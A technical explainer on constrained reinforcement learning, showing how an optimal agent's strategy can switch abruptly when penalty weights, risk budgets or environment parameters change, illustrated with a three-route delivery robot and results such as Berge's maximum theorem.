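# Abrupt Strategy Changes in Constrained Agents When Safety Settings Change

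## What is a constrained agent, and what counts as an abrupt switch?

A constrained agent is a system that chooses actions to get as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm within limits. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, such as delivering parcels quickly. The harm might be collisions, wear on a motor or unsafe replies from a chatbot. Engineers usually build such agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a numerical reward to improve its behaviour by trial and error.

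The designer decides how much harm is acceptable, or how heavily harm counts against reward. Most small changes to these settings alter the agent's best behaviour slightly or not at all, but at certain values a tiny change makes a quite different way of doing the task the best one. This happens in optimisation generally. Arnold (1986), in *Singularities in Optimization Problems*, described how the best solution can jump from one peak of a function to another while the function changes smoothly.

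### States, policies, rewards and costs

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent is in a state s, which contains everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. It takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy, written π, is a rule giving the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps ahead is worth γᵗ times its face value. The total by which one judges a policy is the expected discounted sum

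R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a separate cost signal c(s, a), which accumulates in the same way into an expected total C(π). The cost is separate because a penalty inside the reward can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantees it. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) bases its account of safe reinforcement learning on this model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most common framework in the field.

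In a CMDP, the optimal policy has the highest expected reward among the policies that satisfy the limits. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a CMDP may not have an optimal policy that never randomises, although an ordinary MDP always does. They also recommend costs that equal 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, because a designer can then read the limit as a frequency. If the event is an accident that ends the trip, and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of an accident.

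### Two ways to limit risk

A designer can write the limit directly into the problem, as a risk budget d:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Or the designer can subtract harm from reward at a fixed rate, the penalty weight λ:

maximise R(π) − λC(π).

The budget is in the same units as the harm, while the weight sets how much extra reward justifies each extra unit of harm. With λ = 20, for example, one extra percentage point of accident probability is worth accepting only if it brings at least 0.2 more reward.

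The two forms are closely related, and many algorithms for the budget form use a penalty internally. They raise λ while the cost exceeds d and lower it when the cost is below d. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trains agents this way, updating λ more slowly than the policy.

Even so, fixing λ is a different problem from fixing d. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with a problem in one variable. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 (here π is the number) while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The answer is x = arcsin ε, which changes gradually as the limit tightens. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task is to minimise cos x + λ sin x. This function is concave (it bulges upward) on the interval, so its lowest point is always at one end. For λ below 1 the answer is π/2, which ignores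 the limit entirely, and for λ above 1 it is 0, which sacrifices far more than the limit requires. No value of λ gives an answer in between. The example leaves out randomisation, which alters the comparison for a CMDP, but it shows that the same safety requirement can produce a gradual response when written as a limit and a jump when written as a penalty.

Weights are also hard to choose in practice. Roy and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal while staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping a marker in view 90% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, and only two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and still did the task well. When they added a third requirement, about running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations gave a policy that met all three and did the task well.

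Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits make designers more accountable, because anyone can see when a limit has been relaxed, whereas a lower penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. A language model that must never give unsafe responses may then give a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a model which meets a constraint on its training data may still break it on new data.

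Environment parameters are quantities that no designer chooses, such as the strength of the wind or the grip of a floor. A "setting" is any risk budget (d), penalty weight (λ) or environment parameter whose value varies.

### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a robot must carry a parcel to the far side of a hazardous patch of ground. It has three strategies, or distinct ways of doing the task.

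| Strategy | Route | Reward | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The long way round | 4 | 0 |
| B | Past the edge of the hazard | 7 | 0.10 |
| C | Straight across | 10 | 0.30 |

The rewards are expected undiscounted totals for one trip. They exclude damage from accidents, which counts only as cost. Every gain in reward brings more risk, so the best route depends on the setting. A small change in the risk budget, the penalty weight or the wind near the edge can move the robot from one route to another.

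The example is artificial, but researchers have trained agents on tasks much like it. Tessler and colleagues used a simulated Mars rover on a grid with rocks placed so that shorter paths were riskier. They trained it under two limits on the probability of failure, 0.5 and 0.01, and the rover learned a safer path under the stricter one. These limits are too far apart to show whether the path would change gradually or all at once between them.

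### Value, policy and outcomes

Changing a setting may change the best achievable value, the policy that achieves it, and the outcomes people see, such as the route taken or the accident rate. A switching point is a value of the setting where the optimal strategy changes, and these three can behave quite differently there.

Under a penalty, a small change in the penalty weight λ cannot make the best achievable value jump. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a paper on language models trained by reinforcement learning, gives the standard bound that if no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal action value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). An action value is the expected discounted total reward from taking a given action and behaving optimally afterwards. The bound holds because the reward changes add up to at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), and picking the best action never magnifies a difference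 between two sets of values. With γ = 0.9, changing the rewards by at most 0.01 shifts the values by at most 0.1. If costs are bounded, a small change in λ makes only a small change in the combined reward r − λc, so the bound covers penalty weights too.

No such bound holds for the policy. In the problem with sines and cosines, the lowest achievable penalised total is λ when λ is below 1 and 1 when λ is above 1. This total is continuous at λ = 1, but the solution jumps from one end of the interval to the other there. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simpler example, a grid world in which the reward at horizontal position x is c times x. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if it is negative, so the optimal policy changes only at c = 0. The phenomenon is familiar enough that *Making Complex Decisions*, a textbook chapter, includes an exercise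 on finding every reward threshold at which the optimal policy for a small grid changes.

A change of policy usually changes outcomes. If the robot moves from B to C, its accident rate triples, from 0.10 to 0.30. At the switching point under a penalty, the two routes have equal penalised totals, so someone who watched only that total would miss the increase in accidents. But a change of policy can also be harmless. If two detours had the same length and the same risk, a switch between them would change the route but not the accident rate.

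With a hard limit, the best value itself may also jump. In *Mathematical Models of Catastrophes. Control of Catastrophic Processes*, Arnold, Davydov and colleagues (2006) start with a swimmer who wants to reach the nearest shore. In a one-dimensional lake of length 2a, a swimmer at distance |y| from the centre is a − |y| from land. This distance is continuous but has a kink at the centre, where the best direction reverses. The centre is a tie, a point where two solutions are both best. They then consider problems with a constraint, such as a lake whose shoreline moves with the water level. In some of the typical cases they list, the best value is discontinuous.

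Environment parameters can have a similar effect. In another grid world from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, a treadmill stands between the agent and a reward of 10, and a reward of 1 lies in the other direction. The agent should cross the treadmill if it is faster than the treadmill, and otherwise take the smaller reward. Without discounting, the best total drops from 10 to 1 when the treadmill's speed reaches the agent's. With discounting, an agent that is only barely faster would take so long to cross that the 10 would be worth less than the nearby 1. The switch would therefore come at a lower treadmill speed, where the two discounted rewards are equal. The policy would still change abruptly at that speed, but the best discounted total would no longer drop suddenly.

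A change of strategy is an abrupt switch if the optimal policies on either side of the switching point differ by a fixed amount, however close together the two settings are. A policy that shifts its probabilities from one route to another over a narrow range of settings does not switch abruptly, because it changes quickly but continuously. This distinction is exact in theory but harder to draw from data, because an experiment tests only a finite number of settings, and a steep slope between two of them looks the same as a jump.

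### Optimal agents and trained agents

Most of the theorems on this subject concern an optimal agent, which has the best policy for the current setting and finds the new best policy whenever the setting changes. A trained agent instead has whatever policy its learning algorithm reached. Roy and colleagues note that current deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which represent policies with neural networks, are not guaranteed to find the optimum. Tessler and colleagues likewise prove convergence only to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves. Stronger assumptions such as convexity could guarantee the true optimum, but Tessler and colleagues observe that these do not hold in practice.

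Their results show how large the gap can be. They trained simulated robots to move forward with various fixed penalties on motor torque. A humanoid robot trained with no penalty earned a reward of 617.1, while one trained with λ = 0.1 earned 1,151.8. An agent that maximised reward could not do worse without a penalty than with one, because it could use any policy the penalised agent could. The unpenalised run had evidently settled on a poor local optimum.

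The delivery robot can therefore keep using a route after it has stopped being the best. If a learning algorithm makes only small adjustments, it may stay with the long way round because each slight deviation takes longer or adds risk, even when going straight across would score higher. Arnold and colleagues describe the same obstacle for physical systems in a local minimum of energy. A gradual move towards a lower-energy state would first raise the energy, so the system stays where it is until that minimum disappears. Whether a trained policy behaves like this depends on the algorithm and on how widely it explores, so a theorem about where the optimum switches does not by itself predict when a trained agent will switch.

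### Bifurcations and singularities

Bifurcation theory, one of two branches of mathematics that deal with sudden changes of this sort, studies how a system's solutions change in kind as a parameter varies. The university tutorial *Bifurcations* gives two basic examples: a steady state losing stability and new steady states appearing. In machine learning, the natural counterparts of steady states are the policies that further training no longer changes.

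Singularity theory classifies the degenerate points at which such changes occur. *Singularities, bifurcations, and catastrophes* (Arnol'd, 1983) illustrates degeneracy with the curve y = x³, which is flat at zero but has neither a peak nor a valley there. An arbitrarily small disturbance turns it into y = x³ − εx. This curve has one peak and one valley when ε is positive, but they merge and vanish as ε falls to zero, and the curve has neither when ε is negative. An agent that had settled on that peak would have to move elsewhere. But at a tie, both peaks remain and only their ranking changes. An optimal agent would switch immediately, while a trained one may not switch at all.

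Arnold and colleagues compare degenerate points to a line drawn on a plane. A point placed at random will almost certainly miss the line, but a curve that crosses the line will still cross it if the curve is shifted slightly. Similarly, a penalty weight picked at random will almost never fall exactly on a switching point, but a designer who gradually raises the weight may well pass through one.

Results on the subject come from several fields that developed largely separately. Safe reinforcement learning provides the CMDP and nearly all the experiments. Optimisation theory provides results on how the best solution to a problem depends on the problem's data. *Optimization in Mean and Phase Transitions in Controlled Dynamical Systems* (Arnol'd, 2002) applies singularity theory to optimal control and lists the simplest ways in which the best long-run average of an objective can fail to vary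 smoothly with one parameter. Xu is unusual in applying a classical theorem about sets of best choices to language models, but those proofs also concern optimal policies rather than the trained models in use.

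## Why can a tiny change in a penalty weight flip the best policy?

Each of the delivery robot's routes has a fixed reward and accident probability, so changing the penalty weight λ can affect only its penalised value, which is the reward minus λ times the accident probability. The long way round (A) has no accidents, so its penalised value is always 4. The value is 7 − 0.1λ for the route past the edge (B) and 10 − 0.3λ for the route straight across (C).

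| λ | A | B | C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 | C |
| 15 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | B and C tie |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 4 | B |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 | A and B tie |
| 40 | 4 | 3 | −2 | A |

The best policy switches at λ = 15 and λ = 30. Routes A and C also have equal values at λ = 20, but B has a higher value there, so the best policy does not change.

Suppose the designer lowers λ from 15.1 to 14.9. The best penalised value rises by less than 1%, from 5.49 to 5.53, but the best route changes from B to C and the accident probability triples. The value barely changes because the robot gains 3 units of reward while its penalty also rises by almost exactly 3 units.

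### The upper envelope

The same reasoning covers any CMDP. The expected reward R(π) and expected cost C(π) of a fixed policy π do not depend on λ, so its penalised value is a straight line in λ with slope −C(π). Riskier policies have steeper lines. The best achievable value is the height of the highest line at each λ:

V(λ) = max over π of [ R(π) − λC(π) ].

Mathematicians call this the upper envelope of the lines. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is always optimal, so the envelope has finitely many straight pieces. It is continuous and convex (it never bends downward), with a kink wherever a line with a different slope becomes the highest. For the robot, the slope is −0.3 up to λ = 15, then −0.1 up to λ = 30, then 0. A graph of the best value therefore shows each switch as a change of slope, with no step.

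Letting the robot choose randomly between routes doesn't change this. A robot that tosses a coin between B and C has a penalised value halfway between theirs, so it can match the better route only at λ = 15, where the two routes tie and every mixture of them is optimal.

This picture is standard when a parameter multiplies part of the reward. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) discards the policies that are never needed and finds that each remaining policy is optimal from every state throughout its own interval of the parameter. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) treats a subsidy in the same way and proves that changing it by x changes the best value by at most x/(1 − γ). The robot's best value changes by at most 0.3 for each unit change in λ, because no route has an accident probability above 0.3.

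Convexity also fixes the direction of each switch. Suppose policy 1 is best at λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a higher weight λ₂. Then

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂ and R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the rewards leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ cannot exceed C₁. Raising the penalty weight therefore never increases an optimal agent's expected cost. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a strategy that stops being optimal as λ rises does not become optimal again at a higher weight.

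*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) gives an even smaller example. Its penalty measures how far an action's outcomes depart from the ones a designer prefers. One action earns a reward of 1 and has a penalty of log 4, about 1.386, before weighting. The other has no reward and no penalty. The best action changes when the weight reaches 1/log 4, about 0.721, so the agent earns the full reward at a weight of 0.5 and none at 0.75. The penalised value, however, falls steadily to zero as the weight rises to the switching point, and remains zero at higher weights.

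### Berge's maximum theorem

A continuous best value together with a jumping best choice is not peculiar to straight lines. Claude Berge proved a general theorem about this in 1959. Let θ be a setting, F(θ) the set of allowed choices and f(x, θ) the value of choice x. Write

V(θ) = max { f(x, θ) : x ∈ F(θ) }

for the best value, and S(θ) for the set of choices that attain it. Suppose f is continuous, and F(θ) is non-empty, compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded) and varies continuously with θ. Then V is continuous and S is upper hemicontinuous.

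Upper hemicontinuity is a one-sided form of continuity for sets. If a region that includes none of its boundary points contains every best choice at θ₀, it also contains every best choice at all settings close enough to θ₀. Full continuity also requires each best choice at θ₀ to have best choices near it at every nearby setting. The lecture notes *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) illustrate the difference with a set that contains only 0 when t is below 1 and the whole interval from 0 to 1 when t equals 1. This set is upper hemicontinuous at t = 1 but not fully continuous, because 1 belongs to the set at t = 1 and nothing near 1 belongs to it when t is just below 1.

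The robot's set of best routes also grows at the tie and shrinks immediately afterwards. Leaving mixtures aside, the set is {C} just below λ = 15, {B, C} at 15 and {B} just above.

The proof for S starts with settings θₙ that approach θ and a best choice xₙ at each one, where the xₙ approach some x. Each f(xₙ, θₙ) equals V(θₙ), which approaches V(θ) because V is continuous. Since f is continuous, f(xₙ, θₙ) also approaches f(x, θ). So f(x, θ) = V(θ), and x is a best choice at θ.

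An optimal agent therefore switches strategies only where the old and new strategies tie. The old strategy is optimal just below the switching point and the new one just above it, and both are still optimal at the point itself. Both must therefore have the value V(θ) there, which is why the best value is continuous even though the best strategy changes abruptly.

With a penalty, the agent may use any policy at any weight, so F, the set of allowed policies, never changes and is automatically continuous. A hard limit changes F, so its continuity needs to be checked. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* describes a region of the plane that is a triangle for every angle strictly between 0 and 90 degrees and gets thinner as the angle falls. At 0, the region becomes a half-line that extends right forever. If the task were to go as far right as possible, the best value would be 0 at every small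 positive angle, but there would be no maximum at angle 0.

### From rewards to actions

Berge's theorem applies directly when an agent chooses among whole policies. In an MDP it is often easier to look at one state at a time. Xu follows a change in reward through the optimal action values to the set of optimal actions, and from there to the policy the agent selects. The optimal action values Q satisfy the Bellman equation,

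Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. A change of at most δ in the rewards moves these values by at most δ/(1 − γ), the bound given earlier. In mathematical terms, they are Lipschitz continuous in the reward with constant 1/(1 − γ).

Because the values are continuous, by Berge's theorem the set of optimal actions at each state is upper hemicontinuous in the reward. If every state has exactly one optimal action for all rewards close to the current ones, the policy also varies continuously. With a finite list of actions, the best action at each state then stays the same under any small enough change in the reward.

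At a tie the conclusion reverses. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ are both optimal at state s₀, and the agent's rule for choosing between them picks a₁. Xu proves that some arbitrarily small change in the reward makes a₂ the only best action. The usual difficulty is that changing a reward in one place affects action values in many others. The proof gets round this by starting with the action values it needs and working back to the rewards:

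1. Raise the value of a₂ at s₀ by a small amount ε, leaving the other tied actions at s₀ alone. A smooth "bump" function keeps the new values Q_ε continuous and within ε of the old ones.
2. Define new rewards by solving the Bellman equation for r, so that r_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q_ε(s′, a′) ]. By construction, Q_ε gives the optimal action values for these rewards.
3. Check the size of the change. The new rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)ε, which shrinks to zero with ε.

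For every positive ε, a₂ is strictly better than a₁ at s₀, so the selected action changes abruptly as soon as ε rises above zero.

Choosing at random among the tied actions does not prevent the jump. If there are m of them and the agent gives each a probability of 1/m, the same small change raises the probability of a₂ from 1/m to 1. The total variation distance between the two policies at s₀, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions, is (m − 1)/m. That is at least one half. (A bonus for randomness does remove the jump, at some cost in reward.)

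The proof shows that some small change in the reward breaks the tie, but a small change in λ may not. If two detours have the same expected reward and the same expected cost, their lines coincide and they tie at every weight. If their expected costs differ, as those of B and C do, any change in λ from its value at the tie makes one better than the other. Wu and colleagues describe two actions that both earn a reward of 1, with costs of about 0.29 and 1.39. They tie without a penalty, but the lower-cost action is the only best one at any positive weight, even 0.001. The agent loses no reward by switching to it, so this kind of jump can be useful.

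Such ties may be common in language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a sound derivation and a lucky shortcut can earn the same reward. Xu suggests that a small penalty for length, or a small bonus for correct formatting, can then switch the optimal policy from one style of answer to another, and that designers can use such tie-breakers deliberately. This reasoning applies to an optimal model, and a trained one may behave differently.

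### The action gap

The jump at a tie raises a practical matter: how far is a given policy from the nearest tie? The action gap at a state s is the difference in value between the best action and the next best:

g(s) = Q(s, a*) − max over a ≠ a* of Q(s, a),

where a* is the best action. It is zero when two actions tie. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, proves that if every action value changes by at most ε, the best action stays the same at every state where g(s) > 2ε. The factor of 2 appears because the best action may lose ε while its closest rival gains ε.

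Combining this with the bound of δ/(1 − γ) on action values gives a test in terms of rewards. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) states it as a lemma: if the gap is at least ι at every state, changing the rewards by less than ι(1 − γ)/2 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For costs between 0 and c_max, changing the penalty weight by Δλ changes the combined reward by at most c_max|Δλ|, so the policy is safe as long as

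|Δλ| < ι(1 − γ)/(2c_max).

The delivery robot shows how conservative this test is. If the choice of route is a single decision (γ = 0) and λ = 20, route B is worth 5 and the other two are worth 4, a gap of 1. The largest cost is 0.3, so the test guarantees that B stays best if λ moves by less than 1.67. In fact, B stays best until λ falls by 5 or rises by 10.

The change in λ needed to make two policies tie equals the gap between them divided by the difference in their accident probabilities. B leads both A and C by 1. Its accident probability differs from C's by 0.2, so B and C tie after λ changes by 1/0.2 = 5. It differs from A's by only 0.1, so B and A tie after a change of 10.

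Wu and colleagues give a slightly better test for a penalty added to a task that had none. Penalties only lower values, so the factor of 2 disappears, and the original policy remains optimal while λc_max/(1 − γ) is smaller than the original gap. In their example with log 4, this condition fails exactly at the switching point. For the robot, it guarantees route C for λ below 10, although C is best up to 15. They warn that the bound can be loose when γ is close to 1 and that a designer may not know the gap. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 1 and a largest cost of 1 per step, the guarantee covers only weights below 0.01.

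Adding a little noise to the rewards makes an exact tie unlikely, but the remaining gap may be minute. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* adds an independent random amount between 0 and ω to each reward, and shows that with probability at least 1 − p the gap is then at least

ωp(1 − γ) / (3 × number of states × number of actions²).

With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ω = 0.01 and p = 0.05, this comes to about 0.00000001. That margin is large enough for a proof that needs a unique best policy, but too small for an engineer to rely on.

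The gap can also change gradually as the environment changes. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) shows that if drift changes the action values by at most ε, the smallest gap over all states falls by at most 2ε. For example, a smallest gap of 1 would still be at least 0.6 after the action values changed by at most 0.2.

In a continuous state space, however, the smallest gap is often zero. Pokou shows that when action values vary continuously with the state, the gap is zero on every boundary between regions with different best actions. A small change in λ may move a boundary slightly and alter the action only at states near it. This has no effect on the robot's trips if it never visits those states, but a changed action at a fork in its path can send it along an entirely different route.

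A small gap can also occur when no change of strategy is near. If the robot can step sideways and return to its path with almost no loss, the gap at that state is small even though no other route is close to being best. A large gap at every state the robot visits rules out a switch under small changes, but a small gap at any of those states needs further investigation.

### When the environment changes instead

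A tie can also arise when λ stays fixed but the environment changes. Let λ = 12, and suppose wind multiplies every accident probability by a factor w, with w = 1 on a calm day. The penalised values become 4 for A, 7 − 1.2w for B and 10 − 3.6w for C. Routes B and C tie at w = 1.25, and A and B tie at w = 2.5.

| Wind factor w | Best route | Penalised value | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
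| 1.0 | C | 6.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | C | 5.68 | 0.36 |
| 1.3 | B | 5.44 | 0.13 |
| 2.4 | B | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| 2.6 | A | 4.00 | 0 |

When the wind strengthens past w = 1.25, the accident probability drops from 0.375 to 0.125 because the robot abandons the dangerous route. When the wind weakens past the same point, the robot returns to that route and the accident probability triples. This assumes that the robot knows the wind strength and takes the best route for it. A robot that kept going straight across at w = 1.3 would have an accident on 39% of its trips.

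Stronger wind affects the ranking of routes exactly as a larger penalty weight would, because each route's penalty is λw times its accident probability on a calm day. The agent switches routes at λw = 15 and λw = 30, the same values as before. Raising λ leaves each route's accident probability unchanged, but stronger wind increases it. As the wind strengthens, the agent's accident probability therefore rises steadily between switches and drops at each one.

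Wind on only one route can have the opposite effect. With λ = 18, B is the best route on a calm day. If the wind multiplies only B's risk by w, B and C tie at w = 4/3. Above that, the robot switches to C, which goes straight across, and its accident probability jumps from about 0.13 to 0.30. So the direction of the jump depends on which strategies the environment parameter affects and by how much.

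In longer tasks, an environment parameter usually acts at many steps, and a policy's value plotted against it may be a curve rather than a straight line. Two curves can cross more than once, so a strategy that stops being best may become best again as the parameter keeps changing. The rule that optimal cost never rises with λ has no counterpart for environment parameters.

Discounting can change the treadmill speed at which the best policy switches in the task from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. Suppose the agent moves at one cell per step, the treadmill is five cells long and γ = 0.9, with a reward of 1 three steps away and a reward of 10 beyond the treadmill. The two rewards have the same discounted value when crossing takes about 25 steps, which happens when the treadmill runs at about 0.8 cells per step. Without discounting, the best policy doesn't switch until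 the treadmill reaches one cell per step. The best total reward is discontinuous at that speed because it drops suddenly, so Berge's theorem does not apply.

From examples like this, *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* describes the optimal policy as piecewise continuous in the reward or the dynamics, with "sparse discontinuities". A small increase in the treadmill's speed does not affect an agent that is much faster than the treadmill. This observation is about typical tasks, and the paper acknowledges that one could contrive exceptions. For a penalty weight in a finite CMDP, the upper envelope proves that there are finitely many switching points. But the number of policies that never randomise grows exponentially with the number of states, so counting them does not guarantee that switching points are few or far apart.

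## Does a tighter risk budget cause a jump or a gradual change?

Whether the change is sudden or gradual depends mainly on whether the agent may randomise. An agent that can mix strategies adjusts gradually as the risk budget d tightens, provided some policy still meets the budget. An agent that must pick one strategy and keep to it loses reward in steps, so a small cut in the budget may leave its reward unchanged or remove a large part of it.

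### Counting visits

A CMDP is awkward to analyse in terms of policies, because changing the action in one state can alter how often the agent reaches every other state. It is simpler in terms of visits. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent is in state s and takes action a. The full list of these numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. The total reward is the sum of r(s, a) × ρ(s, a), and the total cost has the same form. The CMDP therefore becomes a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns:

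maximise Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)

subject to

- Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) ≤ d
- Σₐ ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every state s
- ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The equation for each state s sets visits to s equal to starts there plus discounted arrivals.

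To turn a solution back into a policy, divide the expected number of times the agent takes each action in a state by the expected number of visits to that state. If the agent expects to visit a fork twice and to turn left on 1.5 of those visits, it turns left with probability 0.75. The resulting policy looks only at the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory of CMDPs, proves that such policies can match the occupancy measure of any policy, even one that remembers its whole history.

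The budget appears only on the right-hand side of one constraint. Let W(d) be the best reward within budget d. If ρ₁ is the best solution for budget d₁ and ρ₂ is the best for d₂, their average satisfies all the equations, stays within budget (d₁ + d₂)/2 and earns the average of the two rewards. So W at the midpoint is at least the average of W(d₁) and W(d₂), which makes W concave.

W is also made of straight pieces. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) describes the set of occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners all belong to deterministic policies. When policies are plotted with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, the points fill a convex polygon. W(d) follows the polygon's upper edge to its highest point and is flat from there on.

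### How the robot uses its budget

If the delivery robot may choose at random among routes A (reward 4, accident probability 0), B (7, 0.10) and C (10, 0.30), its best policies are as follows.

| Budget d | Best mixture | Reward W(d) | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | half A, half B | 5.50 | 30 |
| 0.10 | B only | 7.00 | any value from 15 to 30 |
| 0.15 | three quarters B, one quarter C | 7.75 | 15 |
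| 0.20 | half B, half C | 8.50 | 15 |
| 0.30 | C only | 10.00 | any value from 0 to 15 |
| 0.40 | C only | 10.00 | 0 |

The last column is the slope of W, the extra reward that each extra unit of risk would buy. This slope is also the penalty weight at which the robot's best mixture is optimal for the penalised problem, and in this role λ is known as the Lagrange multiplier of the budget. It ties W to the best penalised value V(λ):

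W(d) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ V(λ) + λd ].

For example, at d = 0.20 the bracket equals 9 at λ = 10, 8.5 at λ = 15 and 9 at λ = 20. The minimum, 8.5, is the reward in the table.

The proportion of trips on each route changes smoothly with d. Between 0.10 and 0.30, the share of trips that go straight across (route C) is (d − 0.10)/0.20. Below 0.10, no trips use C, and A gradually replaces B as d falls. The policy changes continuously at d = 0.10, although the multiplier doubles there, from 15 to 30, as the budget tightens. Under a penalty, by contrast, the route jumps even when the weight changes smoothly. A budget between 0.10 and 0.30 selects one of the mixtures of B and C that tie at λ = 15.

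This has a practical consequence. Suppose an engineer wants an accident rate of 0.20, works out the correct multiplier, 15, and gives the robot that fixed penalty. An ordinary solver will return a deterministic policy, either B, which leaves half the budget unused, or C, which exceeds the budget by half. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the idea that the right multiplier is enough "seriously flawed" for this reason. The constrained optimum is one of the policies that are optimal at that multiplier, but it must also use exactly the permitted amount of risk. (Algorithms that learn the multiplier during training face a related difficulty.)

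A smooth average can also hide two different behaviours. At d = 0.20, the robot goes straight across on half its trips, each with an accident probability of 0.30. Over 1,000 trips it would have about 200 accidents, as the budget allows, and about 150 of them would happen on the 500 trips straight across. Tightening the budget reduces the number of these trips but not the risk on each one. If the designer meant that no trip should have an accident probability above 0.20, a limit on the average is the wrong constraint. The robot should then always take B, which gives up 1.5 units of reward.

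### One random decision is enough

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved that mixtures this simple are always sufficient when there is one constraint. They studied long-run averages rather than discounted totals, with finitely many states and one state that the system can reach from every other under any policy. They also assumed that the unconstrained optimum exceeds the budget and that some policy stays strictly below it.

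Their proof uses the fact that an optimal agent's cost never rises as λ increases. The cost starts above d at λ = 0 and eventually falls below it. If the cost equals d at some weight, the optimal policy at that weight solves the problem. Otherwise, the cost drops from above d to below it at some weight λ*. The optimal policies converge to one with cost above d as λ approaches λ* from below, and to one with cost below d as λ approaches λ* from above. Both limits are optimal at λ*.

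Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between the two policies. Any such mixture is still optimal at λ*, and its cost changes continuously with the bias, so some bias gives a cost of exactly d. No policy within the budget can get more reward than this mixture, because it would then have a higher penalised value at λ*, and the mixture's is already the highest possible.

A note at the end of the paper strengthens the result by showing that the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions. For discounted problems, this follows from the linear program, which has n balance equations and one budget constraint when there are n states. A corner solution has at most as many positive unknowns as constraints, here n + 1. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive unknown, which leaves at most one for a second action. *Robustness of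 policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) uses the more general result that K budgets require at most K extra actions.

Changing the action in one state can turn a cautious strategy into a reckless one. Suppose the robot's map has 1,000 positions and the routes divide at a single fork. A policy must specify an action for every position, including those the robot never reaches, so the policies for B and C can agree at all 999 positions other than the fork. For example, both can prescribe the same careful steering in the middle of the hazard, although only a robot that turned that way at the fork will ever need it. Changing the action at the fork changes 0.1% of the policy's entries but almost every position the robot visits on the trip.

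*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that this is the usual case. The Pareto front is the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on one. When the two objectives are reward and safety, the front is the rising part of W. If the agent has some chance of starting in every state, then for almost all rewards and transition probabilities, the policies at neighbouring corners of the front differ in the action at exactly one state. Gradually changing the action probabilities in one state moves the totals along a straight line, whereas moving between policies that differ in several states almost always traces a curve, which cannot be an edge of the polygon. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a similar "Line Theorem" for the values at all starting states.

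The totals move along this line at an uneven rate when the agent can return to the state where it randomises. Denardo and colleagues show that if the agent chooses action a with probability σ(a) on each visit, the equivalent weight on the policy "always choose a" is proportional to σ(a)/n(a), where n(a) is the expected number of visits to that state under that policy. Suppose a left turn always leads onward, while a right turn brings the robot back to the fork three times out of four, so that always turning right means four visits on average. A fair coin at the fork gives weights in the ratio 0.5/1 to 0.5/4, so it has the same expected totals as always turning left on 80% of trips and always turning right on the other 20%. The individual trips differ, though, because a robot that flips a coin on each visit may turn right, come back and then turn left.

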